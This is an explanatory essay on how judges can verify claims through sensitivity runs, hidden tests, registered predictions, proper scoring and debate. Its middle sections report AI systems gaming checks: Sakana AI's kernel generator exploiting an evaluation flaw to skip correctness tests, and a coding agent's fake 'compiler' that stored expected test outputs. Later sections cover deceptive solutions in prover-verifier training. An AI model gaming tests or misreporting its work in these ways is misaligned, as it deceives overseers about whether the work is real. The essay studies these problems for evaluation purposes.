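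One input is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than the same loss today. The table shows what a $100 loss in 100 years is worth now at five rates. It also gives the social cost of carbon for 2020 at each rate, which Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) calculated with the 2023 version of DICE in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*.

| Discount rate | $100 lost in 100 years counts as | Social cost of a ton of CO2 |
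|---|---|---|
| 1% | $36.97 | $485 |
| 2% | $13.80 | $176 |
| 3% | $5.20 | $87 |
| 4% | $1.98 | $49 |
| 5% | $0.76 | $32 |

The highest estimate is 15 times the lowest, although the same program computed both correctly. Someone can choose 1% to support strict climate policy or 5% to oppose it.

Economists usually build the rate from two parts:

discount rate = pure time preference + (η × growth in consumption per person)

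Pure time preference is how much less people's welfare counts just because they live later. The second part reflects the expectation that future people will be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. η measures how quickly the value of that dollar falls as people get richer. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, compares Nicholas Stern's choices with Nordhaus's. Stern argued on ethical grounds for a time preference of about zero and set η to 1. Nordhaus tried to match market data and used a time preference of 1.5% and an η of 2. If consumption grows by 2% a year, Stern's discount rate is about 2% and Nordhaus's is 5.5%. Stern estimated the social cost of carbon at above $200, and Nordhaus at about $20 or less. Pindyck says each would have found a figure close to the other's if they had exchanged their assumptions about discounting, temperature, damage and the cost of cutting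 emissions.

Pindyck concludes that such models "can be used to obtain almost any result one desires". A claimant can do this without being dishonest about any single input. If a model has five uncertain inputs, each with three defensible values, there are 3^5 = 243 versions of it. The claimant can run them all and publish only the most convenient one.

The obvious defense is a sensitivity run, in which the judge changes an input and sees how much the result changes. The table above shows one. Barrage and Nordhaus also replaced their own estimate that 3 °C of warming would cost 3.1% of world output with other researchers' estimate of 9%. This raised the social cost to $124, from $50 or $66 depending on the climate policy assumed.

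Some modelers prefer to give each uncertain input a range of probabilities and run the model thousands of times. Pindyck objects that nobody knows the right probabilities or even the right equations. He argues, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), that simply varying the most important inputs and rerunning the model is more transparent. But changing the inputs can't show what would happen if the equations were different. Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Models as Economic Guides* makes a similar point about the climate models themselves, that measuring a prediction's uncertainty means measuring the uncertainty in the model's structure and physical approximations as well as its parameters.

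The judge can also choose the inputs himself, preferably before he sees any results, so that the claimant can't use the discount rate to steer the answer. This works well for DICE because much of the disagreement comes from that rate. Barrage and Nordhaus found that several models give similar results once it is fixed. For example, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* used a separate open-source model called GIVE and reported an average of $185 at a rate of 2%, close to the $176 from DICE. But GIVE's estimates ranged from $44 to $413, and models that rely on some of the same research can share its errors.

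A model may match the past only because its author adjusted it until it did. The judge can guard against this by keeping some data from the modeler. If the author has seen the data only up to 2000, a good match for the following years is much better evidence than a good match for earlier ones. The judge could use this test on the part of DICE that calculates carbon dioxide in the air from emissions, but not on its estimate of the damage from 3 °C of warming, because no modern economy has been through that. Barrage and Nordhaus built that estimate from 1.6% of output in published studies, 1% for climate tipping points, and 0.5% that they added on their own judgment for effects the studies left out. Data also can't settle how much the welfare of future generations should count.

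DICE can therefore demonstrate a conditional claim, such as "with these equations and a discount rate of 2%, the social cost of carbon is $176," which any judge can check by running the program. Pindyck thinks the models are close to useless for policy because the conditions are so uncertain. Barrage and Nordhaus reply that a simple model can still clarify the trade-off between present and future consumption. Both views can be right, provided nobody presents the $176 without its conditions.

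### A faster program that skipped the work

Claims about software seem easier to check because the judge can test the program itself instead of a model of it. If a claimant says his program is ten times as fast as the standard one, the judge can run both and time them. But the judge must also check that the faster program gives the right answers, since it may be faster only because it skips necessary work.

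In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that wrote *kernels*, small programs that do the heavy calculations of machine learning on graphics chips. The company said the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions, but outsiders who tested them couldn't reproduce the speedups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that its AI had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness test.

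This could have happened without anyone at the company intending it. The system produced many kernels and kept the fastest that passed, which favored kernels that skipped work. A few false results can also distort an average. If 99 kernels are 1.5 times as fast as before and one appears to be 100 times as fast, the average speedup is about 2.5 times.

Seven months later, Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI published a more careful study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). They ran an AI system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual test set for such programs. Some kernels passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Excluding the flawed tasks lowered the average speedup from 3.13 times to 1.49. One weakness was that KernelBench tested each kernel on inputs of a single size and type, so a kernel could pass without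 working on any others. The researchers' replacement benchmark varies the inputs and starting conditions, and the system still achieved real speedups of up to 2.5 times on some of its tasks.

Other researchers have to allow for this when they use the original results. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, a paper from March 2026, compares new kernels with those in Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest kernel marked as correct, reviewed it for cheating, and moved on to the next fastest if it failed.

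A kernel can also be correct and fast without being useful. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up kernels from the same test set. The researchers timed each kernel alone and then as part of training a full AI model. In 73.8% of cases the kernel was faster alone but did not speed up the full task, so a judge who cares about training time should measure it directly.

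### Passing the tests without doing the task

Developers usually show that software works by running automated tests. The main experiment by Zhao and colleagues measured how reliable this evidence is. They gave AI coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to an entire operating system. Each agent received a written description of what the program had to do, along with tests it could run any number of times. These visible tests covered one feature at a time. The researchers kept back a second set that combined the same features as a real user would. The description covered everything the hidden tests required, and for every task the researchers had a program that passed both sets.

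Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden ones varied widely. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its features worked separately, but it couldn't answer a query that needed several at once. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the researchers organized the search for better versions. Good and bad programs alike passed the visible tests, so passing them had a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

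The most extreme case involved a C compiler, which translates code written in C into instructions for a computer. One agent produced a "compiler" that stored the expected results of the visible tests and did no translating. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded it because the fake scored higher on the visible tests.

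Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between the two scores "reward hacking", but most of it came from programs that were incomplete or badly designed. This distinction matters to someone training an AI system but less to a judge, because the claim that the program works is false either way. The gap is a poor measure of quality on its own, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

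The problem was worse for larger programs. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points among those that needed more than 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small tasks also went badly. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so current models may do better than those in the experiment, which date from early 2026 or before.

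Showing the agents more tests didn't reliably help. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. Giving the agents more time to search didn't remove the gap either.

Even a large and respected set of tests can leave out part of the task. Claude had written another C compiler, 186,000 lines long, which passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests by Zhao and colleagues and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid code that it should have rejected, such as a call that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard collection contained only valid programs, so it did not test for this.

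A judge can get strong evidence from hidden tests if he draws them at random from the uses he cares about. The result applies only to the kinds of use he sampled, so he has to include invalid inputs if he wants the program to handle them. He should also run the tests where the program can't interfere with the scoring. If the claimant revises the program after learning the results, the revision counts as another attempt and needs fresh tests.

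## Predictions that could turn out wrong

A claimant can offer a demonstration by predicting something nobody knows yet. He can't study the answer beforehand, and the judge can check the prediction by waiting to see what happens. The philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories should face such tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, he held that scientists should reject a theory if its predictions fail, and accept it only tentatively if they succeed. He also wanted the predictions to be risky, meaning that they would probably fail if the theory were false.

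A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a claim if it would probably have failed were the claim false. Suppose somebody claims to have a method for forecasting earthquakes. If he predicts a magnitude 5 earthquake somewhere in the world next month, he will be right whether or not his method works, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Now suppose he names a week and a city that has such an earthquake about once in 20 years. His chance of being right by luck is about one in 1,000. Even if his method is right only half the time, a success is about 500 times as likely with the method as by luck, which raises the probability of his claim from 1% to about 83%. A failure only halves the odds of his claim, because the method often fails anyway. One failure refutes a claim only if the claim guaranteed success.

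Popper would have objected to this use of his idea, since he didn't think successful predictions could show that a theory was even probably true. But a judge who has to act on a claim needs to know how much a successful prediction should raise their confidence in it.

### The bright spot in a shadow

In 1818 the French Academy of Sciences held a competition to explain the properties of light. Augustin-Jean Fresnel, a civil engineer, entered a theory that light consists of waves. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed light consists of particles and looked for a flaw in Fresnel's theory. He worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disk should have a bright spot at its center. All the light that passes close to the edge travels the same distance to the center, so the waves arrive in step and reinforce each other. Particles moving in straight lines would leave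 the center dark.

Poisson thought the spot was absurd. François Arago, who headed the committee, attached a 2-millimeter metal disk to a glass plate with wax, shone a light on it and saw the spot.

If Poisson had given the wave theory a 1% probability, and the spot a 1% chance of appearing if the theory was wrong, seeing the spot should have raised his probability for the theory to about 50%. He also knew that Fresnel hadn't adjusted the theory to produce the spot, because Poisson had derived that prediction himself. Arago later noted that two astronomers had observed such a spot a century earlier. That would matter if Fresnel had known about their observation and built his theory to fit it.

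*State of the field*, a review of the debate about novel predictions, notes that scholars disagree about whether Fresnel's contemporaries gave the spot special weight. The spot supported only part of what Fresnel believed. He thought light waves traveled through an elastic medium that filled all of space. Physicists have since abandoned the medium and now describe light as both wave and particle, though the spot can still be observed.

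### Handwashing in Vienna

A prediction can come true without persuading the people who most need to hear it. In the 1840s the General Hospital in Vienna had two maternity clinics, the first staffed by doctors and medical students and the second by midwives. Childbed fever, an infection, killed many more women in the first. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician, concluded that doctors who performed autopsies were carrying "cadaverous particles" to the women on their hands. If he was right, washing with chlorine should reduce the deaths, and he introduced it in mid-May.

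Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the figures for the doctors' clinic:

| Period | Women admitted | Deaths | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | 18,793 | 2,117 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | 1,523 | 75 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | 312 | 57 | 18.3% |
| June 1847 to February 1849, with washing | 6,189 | 122 | 2.0% |

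In 1848, the only full calendar year of washing, both clinics had a rate of 1.3%.

Deaths fell in November 1846, before anyone was washing with chlorine, which seems to count against Semmelweis. He pointed out that another assistant, who rarely performed autopsies, had taken over that autumn. Deaths rose again when Semmelweis, who performed them regularly, returned in March. This fits his theory well, but he came up with the explanation afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the fall he predicted.

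Most of Semmelweis's colleagues rejected his theory. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, put much of the blame on early publication. In late 1847 a supporter published the results of the first seven months of hand washing, when the death rate was 3.04%. Semmelweis's superior, Professor Klein, compared this with 5.6% for the five months before and attributed the difference to natural variation. The 5.6% was probably a mistake, because a table gave 912 births for February when the real number was almost certainly 312. The corrected rate is 7.8%. Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, also dismissed the results as chance and doubted that the small amount of matter under a doctor's nails could kill anyone. Lynøe and colleagues think the standing of such men counted for more than the evidence.

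Klein's objection was reasonable at first. In 1841 the clinic's monthly rate had ranged from 0.74% to 22.55%, so a few good months could easily have occurred without washing. A low rate for 21 months was much harder to explain as a fluctuation, but Semmelweis didn't publish the 1848 results until 1861. A colleague proposed a commission to evaluate the evidence, but it never began work because Klein protested and a government ministry intervened. Klein and Semmelweis had not agreed in advance how low the rate had to fall, or for how long, so Klein could always call the latest result a fluctuation.

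Many doctors adopted the washing but rejected the explanation. This was fairly sensible, because the fall in deaths was strong evidence that washing worked but weaker evidence about why. Semmelweis's first explanation was too narrow. In October 1847, women became infected after doctors had examined a living patient with an infected tumor, so he extended his theory to include decaying matter from living people.

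### How to get ten predictions right by luck

Someone making a false claim wants predictions that look risky but aren't. One way to get them is to be vague. "Markets will face a difficult autumn" fits almost any autumn, and the claimant can decide afterwards what it meant. Another way is to report selectively. Someone who makes 200 predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true, can expect to get about ten right and can mention only those.

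A well-known swindle does this with specific predictions. The swindler writes to 1,024 people about a share price, telling half that it will rise next week and half that it will fall. The following week he writes only to the 512 who received the correct prediction, and splits them in half again. After ten weeks of this, one reader has seen ten correct predictions in a row.

The reader reasons that a guesser would get every prediction right only once in 1,024 attempts. If she first gave the swindler a 1% chance of having a real method, she now gives him 91%. But his scheme always leaves one reader who has seen only correct predictions, even if he knows nothing about shares. Her experience therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence that he has a method. She would need to see the 1,023 wrong letters as well.

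The same thing can happen without a swindler if 1,024 sincere analysts guess and newspapers interview the one who was right ten times, so striking track records are hard to assess. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder with nearly the same record and believes him.

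One Kalshi trader multiplied his money by about 55,000, the sixth-best return in the platform's history. An unskilled gambler betting at fair odds has at most a one-in-55,000 chance of doing that, so the result would be excellent evidence of skill if the judge had picked this trader beforehand. But the judge heard about him because he won. If a million unskilled gamblers each started with $35 and bet at fair odds, up to 18 could be expected to do as well. How impressive his return is depends on how many people tried and how boldly they bet.

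### Registration, full counts and scoring rules

A judge can guard against vagueness by having the claimant register a dated prediction, in words that would let a stranger decide whether it came true. Having the claimant register every prediction also guards against selective reporting, because the judge can then count the failures too.

Many honest predictions are probabilities. If a forecaster says there is a 70% chance of rain, neither a wet day nor a dry one proves him wrong, so his forecast needs a score. The most common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. The table shows the penalties for a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70%, depending on the probability he reports.

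| Forecast he gives | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Penalty he should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

He does best by saying what he believes. This always holds, because if he believes *p* and says *q*, his expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

and the second term disappears only when *q* equals *p*. A scoring rule with this property is *proper*. Leaving out the squaring would ruin it. With the plain difference as the penalty, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration. A prize for first place can have the same effect even under a proper rule, since an extreme forecast that happens to be right may be the only way to win.

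### Passing a test without knowing anything

Another test is *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when he says 70%, and likewise for every other percentage he gives. A good forecaster must be calibrated, but calibration is far from enough. Suppose it rains every second day. Someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless, with a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who says 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry one scores 0.01.

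That example depends on simple weather, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated whatever it does. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can beat him by sending rain whenever he puts the chance of rain below 50% and sunshine otherwise. But if he chooses his forecasts partly at random, he can make his stated probabilities match the actual frequencies as closely as he likes in the long run.

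A set of lecture slides by Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, includes a simple version in which the forecaster says only 25% or 75%. To pass, he needs rain on at most half of his 25% days and at least half of his 75% days, in the long run. Suppose that after 100 days his record is as follows:

- he said 25% on 40 days and it rained on 24, which is 4 more than half
- he said 75% on 60 days and it rained on 27, which is 3 fewer than half

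He now says 25% with probability 3/7 and 75% with probability 4/7, favoring the forecast with the smaller error. If it rains, the error in his 25% record grows by half a day if he said 25%, and the error in his 75% record shrinks by half a day if he said 75%. Dry weather has the opposite effect. When each change is weighted by the size of the error it affects, the expected increase and decrease cancel, because 4 × 3/7 = 3 × 4/7. The errors therefore grow much more slowly than the number of days, so as a share of all days they shrink towards zero. When only one of the two records is in error, he gives the other forecast. The method requires only that he sees each day's weather and that the weather can't depend on his random choice.

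One might hope that a better test would catch him. Sandroni proved in 2003 that this hope fails for a wide class of tests. In Pomatto's statement of the theorem, the forecaster first announces a complete theory, which gives a probability for every possible course of events. The test must meet two conditions:

1. It reaches a verdict in finite time.
2. A forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with at least some fixed probability, say 95%, whatever those probabilities are.

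An ignorant forecaster who knows the test can then choose a theory at random in a way that brings his chance of passing as close to 95% as he likes, whatever happens.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) drops the requirement that a test pass a forecaster within a finite time. It assumes instead that the judge rejects a theory using only the outcomes so far and the forecasts the theory gave for them. A judge who receives one forecast a day has only this information. The result covers calibration tests and many others, and collecting more data doesn't help the judge. But the forecaster must know the test, or at least how likely the judge is to choose each of several tests. A secret test can still catch the forecaster, because no single strategy works against every test of this kind.

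The proof uses the *minimax theorem*, which applies to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, if you knew how often your opponent chose each move, you could always find a reply that at least broke even on average. The theorem implies that you can guarantee the same average result without this knowledge by mixing your moves at random, in this case playing each a third of the time.

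The test can be treated as a game between the forecaster and Nature. If the forecaster knew the probabilities Nature was using, he could announce them and pass 95% of the time, because the judge designed the test to accept anyone who knows the truth. By the minimax theorem, some random mixture of theories must do almost as well against every possible sequence of weather. The theorem has technical conditions, which the restrictions on the test help to satisfy. The judge therefore can't make the test sound while requiring it to be complete for every possible truth.

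A judge can avoid this result by demanding a low Brier score, but he then gives up completeness. If he requires a score below 0.2 and the event is a fair coin toss, the best possible expert will say 50%, score 0.25 and fail.

### Ways around the theorems

The judge may be willing to give up completeness for some theories. Suppose he considers only claimants who say they can predict each day's weather with 90% accuracy, and asks for at least 80 correct calls out of 100. A claimant with that ability passes more than 99.9% of the time, while someone guessing by coin toss passes less than once in a billion attempts. But the judge must then turn away an expert who truthfully says that the chance of rain is 50%. Olszewski and Sandroni show that a different restriction, requiring every forecast to lie between two limits such as 20% and 80%, leaves the test open to manipulation. Their proof doesn't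 apply if the judge instead forbids forecasts near 50%.

If the forecaster announces a complete theory, the judge can also use what the theory implies about events that haven't happened. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed such a test, which an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass. Pomatto gives a simple example about a series of swans. Under any theory, a long enough run of white swans followed eventually by a black one is very unlikely. The judge works out how long the run must be for its probability under the forecaster's theory to be less than 5%, and rejects the theory if the first black swan comes after a run at least that long. A true expert therefore fails less than 5% of the time. An ignorant forecaster can choose at random among several theories, but each has its own required run length. If the first black swan comes after the longest of these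 runs, all his theories fail.

This shows that such tests are possible, but this one is hardly practical because it catches an ignorant forecaster only if the swans happen to arrive in that order. The judge may also never be able to give a final pass, since a black swan could always come later. This resembles Popper's view that evidence can refute a universal claim but never verify it. Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) found that demanding a falsifiable theory doesn't separate informed experts from uninformed ones, but some contracts do, by penalizing an expert when the data refute his theory.

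The theorems also prove only that a winning strategy exists, not that anyone can compute it. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra constructed a test that runs quickly, but an ignorant forecaster can reliably fool it only if he can solve problems thought to be too hard for any computer. Foster and Vohra's own method is easy to compute, so computational difficulty protects a judge only if he chooses a test that is hard to fool.

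The most practical escape is to compare rivals. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a judge can identify him by asking whose forecasts made the actual events more probable, unless the two forecasts are nearly the same. Suppose one forecaster always says 50%, while the other says 90% or 10% and leans the right way on nine days out of ten. The likelihood ratio in favor of the second is

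(0.9/0.5)^9 × (0.1/0.5) ≈ 40

after only ten days. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast his rival gives. The first forecaster is calibrated overall, but on the days when his rival says 90% it rains far more often than the 50% he predicted. A comparison can't establish that the better forecaster is good, though, because both may be ignorant.

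### AI forecasters against the best humans

Forecasting tournaments combine most of these remedies. Organizers write precise questions, record every forecast before the answer is known, and compare many forecasters on the same questions using a proper scoring rule. By late 2026, the best AI systems were doing about as well as the best human forecasters.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten AI systems with ten professional forecasters. It uses a logarithmic score based on the ratio of the two teams' probabilities. When an event happens, the AI team's score on a yes-or-no question is

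100 × ln(AI team's probability ÷ human team's probability)

so a negative score means that the humans did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for six seasons. The last column shows what each score would mean for an event that happened and to which the humans had given an 80% chance.

| Season | AI team's average score | AI forecast that would give this score |
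|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The summer difference was far too small to distinguish from chance. The experts kept an advantage as individuals, since four of the ten beat every AI system, but in the spring experts had taken the top nine places. Selection also affected the AI team's result, since a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08. For the spring comparison, Metaculus had chosen its ten systems on a separate set of questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a system onto the team.

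In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in an open competition with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also came second and fifth. With that many entrants, the winner was probably lucky as well as skilled, but it is harder to attribute three of the top five places to luck.

A third, more controversial comparison comes from ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. The result fell within that range, but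 the range covered almost two years, so the prediction was not very risky.

The humans in that comparison made their forecasts in 2024 and the newer AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the questions' difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with old human forecasts instead of with people forecasting alongside them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn. The Metaculus comparisons don't have this weakness, because people and AI systems answered the same questions in the same season.

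ForecastBench also tests so many systems that some will do well by luck. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined questions taken from prediction markets, where forecasters see the market's current price and could copy it. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than the price. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests, although the top AI system and the superforecasters' median came close. A system that matches the best humans on these questions may therefore add little information beyond the market price.

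Developers can also test an AI system on past events by giving it only the information available at the time. This produces thousands of scored forecasts without waiting, but it has the same weakness as a simulation tuned to match the past. The answers may also have been in the model's training data. A judge should give much more weight to forecasts that the developer registered before the events.

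## What experiments show about judges who can check

The argument for checkable demonstrations depends on judges checking them and drawing the right conclusions. Researchers have tested whether people and AI models do this, usually by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they accept it.

### Explanations that people can check

In most experiments, explanations of an AI system's recommendations did not help people notice the bad ones, although researchers had hoped they would. Sometimes the explanations made people trust wrong answers more. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

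They count a result as a success if a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. They sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer. It did in five cases, and in all five the pair did better than either alone. The pair also did better in three of the other 24, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

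The same kind of explanation can be checkable for one question and not for another. Suppose an AI system says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted source. A reader can settle the question by reading that sentence. Now suppose the system calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The reader may find this reassuring even though the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible.

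If people can verify answers, even a bad adviser is useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who labels 80% of images correctly and an AI system that labels only 10% correctly. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she can accept those answers and label the other images herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, and the tasks differed in many other ways. Making checking easier or harder while keeping the task the same gives better evidence. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) did this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five experiments with 731 crowd workers.

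Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. It was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so participants could check the suggestion by following the line. The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions:

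- In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference. In the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced wrongful acceptance.
- Some people received the route in words ("left, up, right" and so on). They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no route at all.
- People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.
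- When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

The written and highlighted routes contain the same information, so they are equally sound as certificates. They differ only in how much work they take to check, and that difference determined whether the certificate helped. A check therefore has to be within the judge's abilities and easy compared with simply trusting the claimant. The maze experiments don't show how people would cope with deception, because the simulated AI never disguised its errors. A dishonest claimant wouldn't highlight his own mistakes, though a separate program could do it for the judge.

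People may also ignore evidence that is easy to reach. In one experiment, participants opened at least one of the sources behind an AI system's answer only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, later showed 208 crowd workers an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, with the evidence one click away in the same window, and asked whether they would use each verdict or do more research. Participants most often named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but relied on it less when they also had a written explanation. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment couldn't measure how much it improved their decisions.

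### Judging a solution in 45 seconds

OpenAI's prover-verifier training rewarded a large model for writing math solutions that a small model could check. Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether the training made the solutions easier for people to judge. They gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected almost 16,000 judgments. The solutions came from the model before this training, from the model at several rounds of it, and from a model trained only to get the right answer. Each person saw an even mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each source.

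In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people judged the solutions from before the training fairly reliably. They were slower on solutions from the model trained only for correctness and made nearly twice as many errors. With the checkable solutions, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end they did about as well as they had with the original solutions, even though the model was solving many more problems.

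The training therefore kept solutions readable while the model improved, but it didn't make people better judges than they were at the start. It is encouraging that people benefited at all, because the only verifier during training was a small AI model. However, the incorrect solutions in this test were mistakes by a model meant to be helpful, so the test gives little evidence about soundness against solutions written to deceive.

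In an earlier pilot, Kirchner and colleagues showed deceptive solutions to ten people, who caught most of them but fewer in later rounds. Everyone saw the rounds in the same order over about a month, so they may have caught fewer because they became tired or careless. If that doesn't explain the decline, it points to a risk in this kind of training. The deceptive model could keep getting better at fooling people, because they didn't learn from each round's deceptive solutions as the small verifier did.

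The results may not carry over to other subjects, because in grade-school math the judge has everything he needs to check the solution himself.

### Debates with verified quotations

Often only the claimant has the evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) imitated this situation by asking judges questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. Each question had one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer. In a debate, two AI models that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. In consultancy, the comparison format, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In both formats, a tool marked a quotation as verified if its words exactly matched the story.

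| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Each answer was equally likely to be right, so a human verdict after a debate had a likelihood ratio of about 88 ÷ 12, or 7.3. That is much higher than in the persuasion experiments without a check, but it would raise the probability of a claim from 1% to only about 7%.

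Judges had verified quotations both in debates and with a single adviser, so the advantage of debate doesn't measure the value of checking. A smaller experiment isolated the effect of the quotations by showing an AI judge only arguments, only quotations, or both. The judge was least accurate with only arguments, because the models defending wrong answers could lie more easily. It was more accurate with only quotations than with both, as we would expect if arguments help false claims more than true ones.

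When the researchers generated several arguments and kept the most persuasive, a single adviser became more misleading and the AI judge's accuracy fell. In debates, the judge's accuracy rose because the side with the correct answer improved more than the other side. An opponent who can quote the same text may therefore prevent some of the harm from selecting for persuasiveness.

A verified quotation proves only that the words appear in the story, and the judge still has to decide whether they answer the question. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Khan and colleagues caution that their results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence. Otherwise the dishonest debater could invent a different plot, and the judge could not find out.

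Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tried the two formats on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which judges already had strong opinions. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream scientific views about the disease and half were skeptical of them. All the judges rated claims as true or false before and after hearing from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which cited reference sources in both formats. Each format had 448 sessions.

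| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points, but its lead over a single adviser was much smaller among the skeptics and could have been due to chance. The lead was smaller because the single adviser made skeptical judges somewhat more accurate and mainstream judges less accurate. The skeptics also started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so most of the correct answers can't have seemed very improbable to them. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about truths that a judge finds hard to believe.

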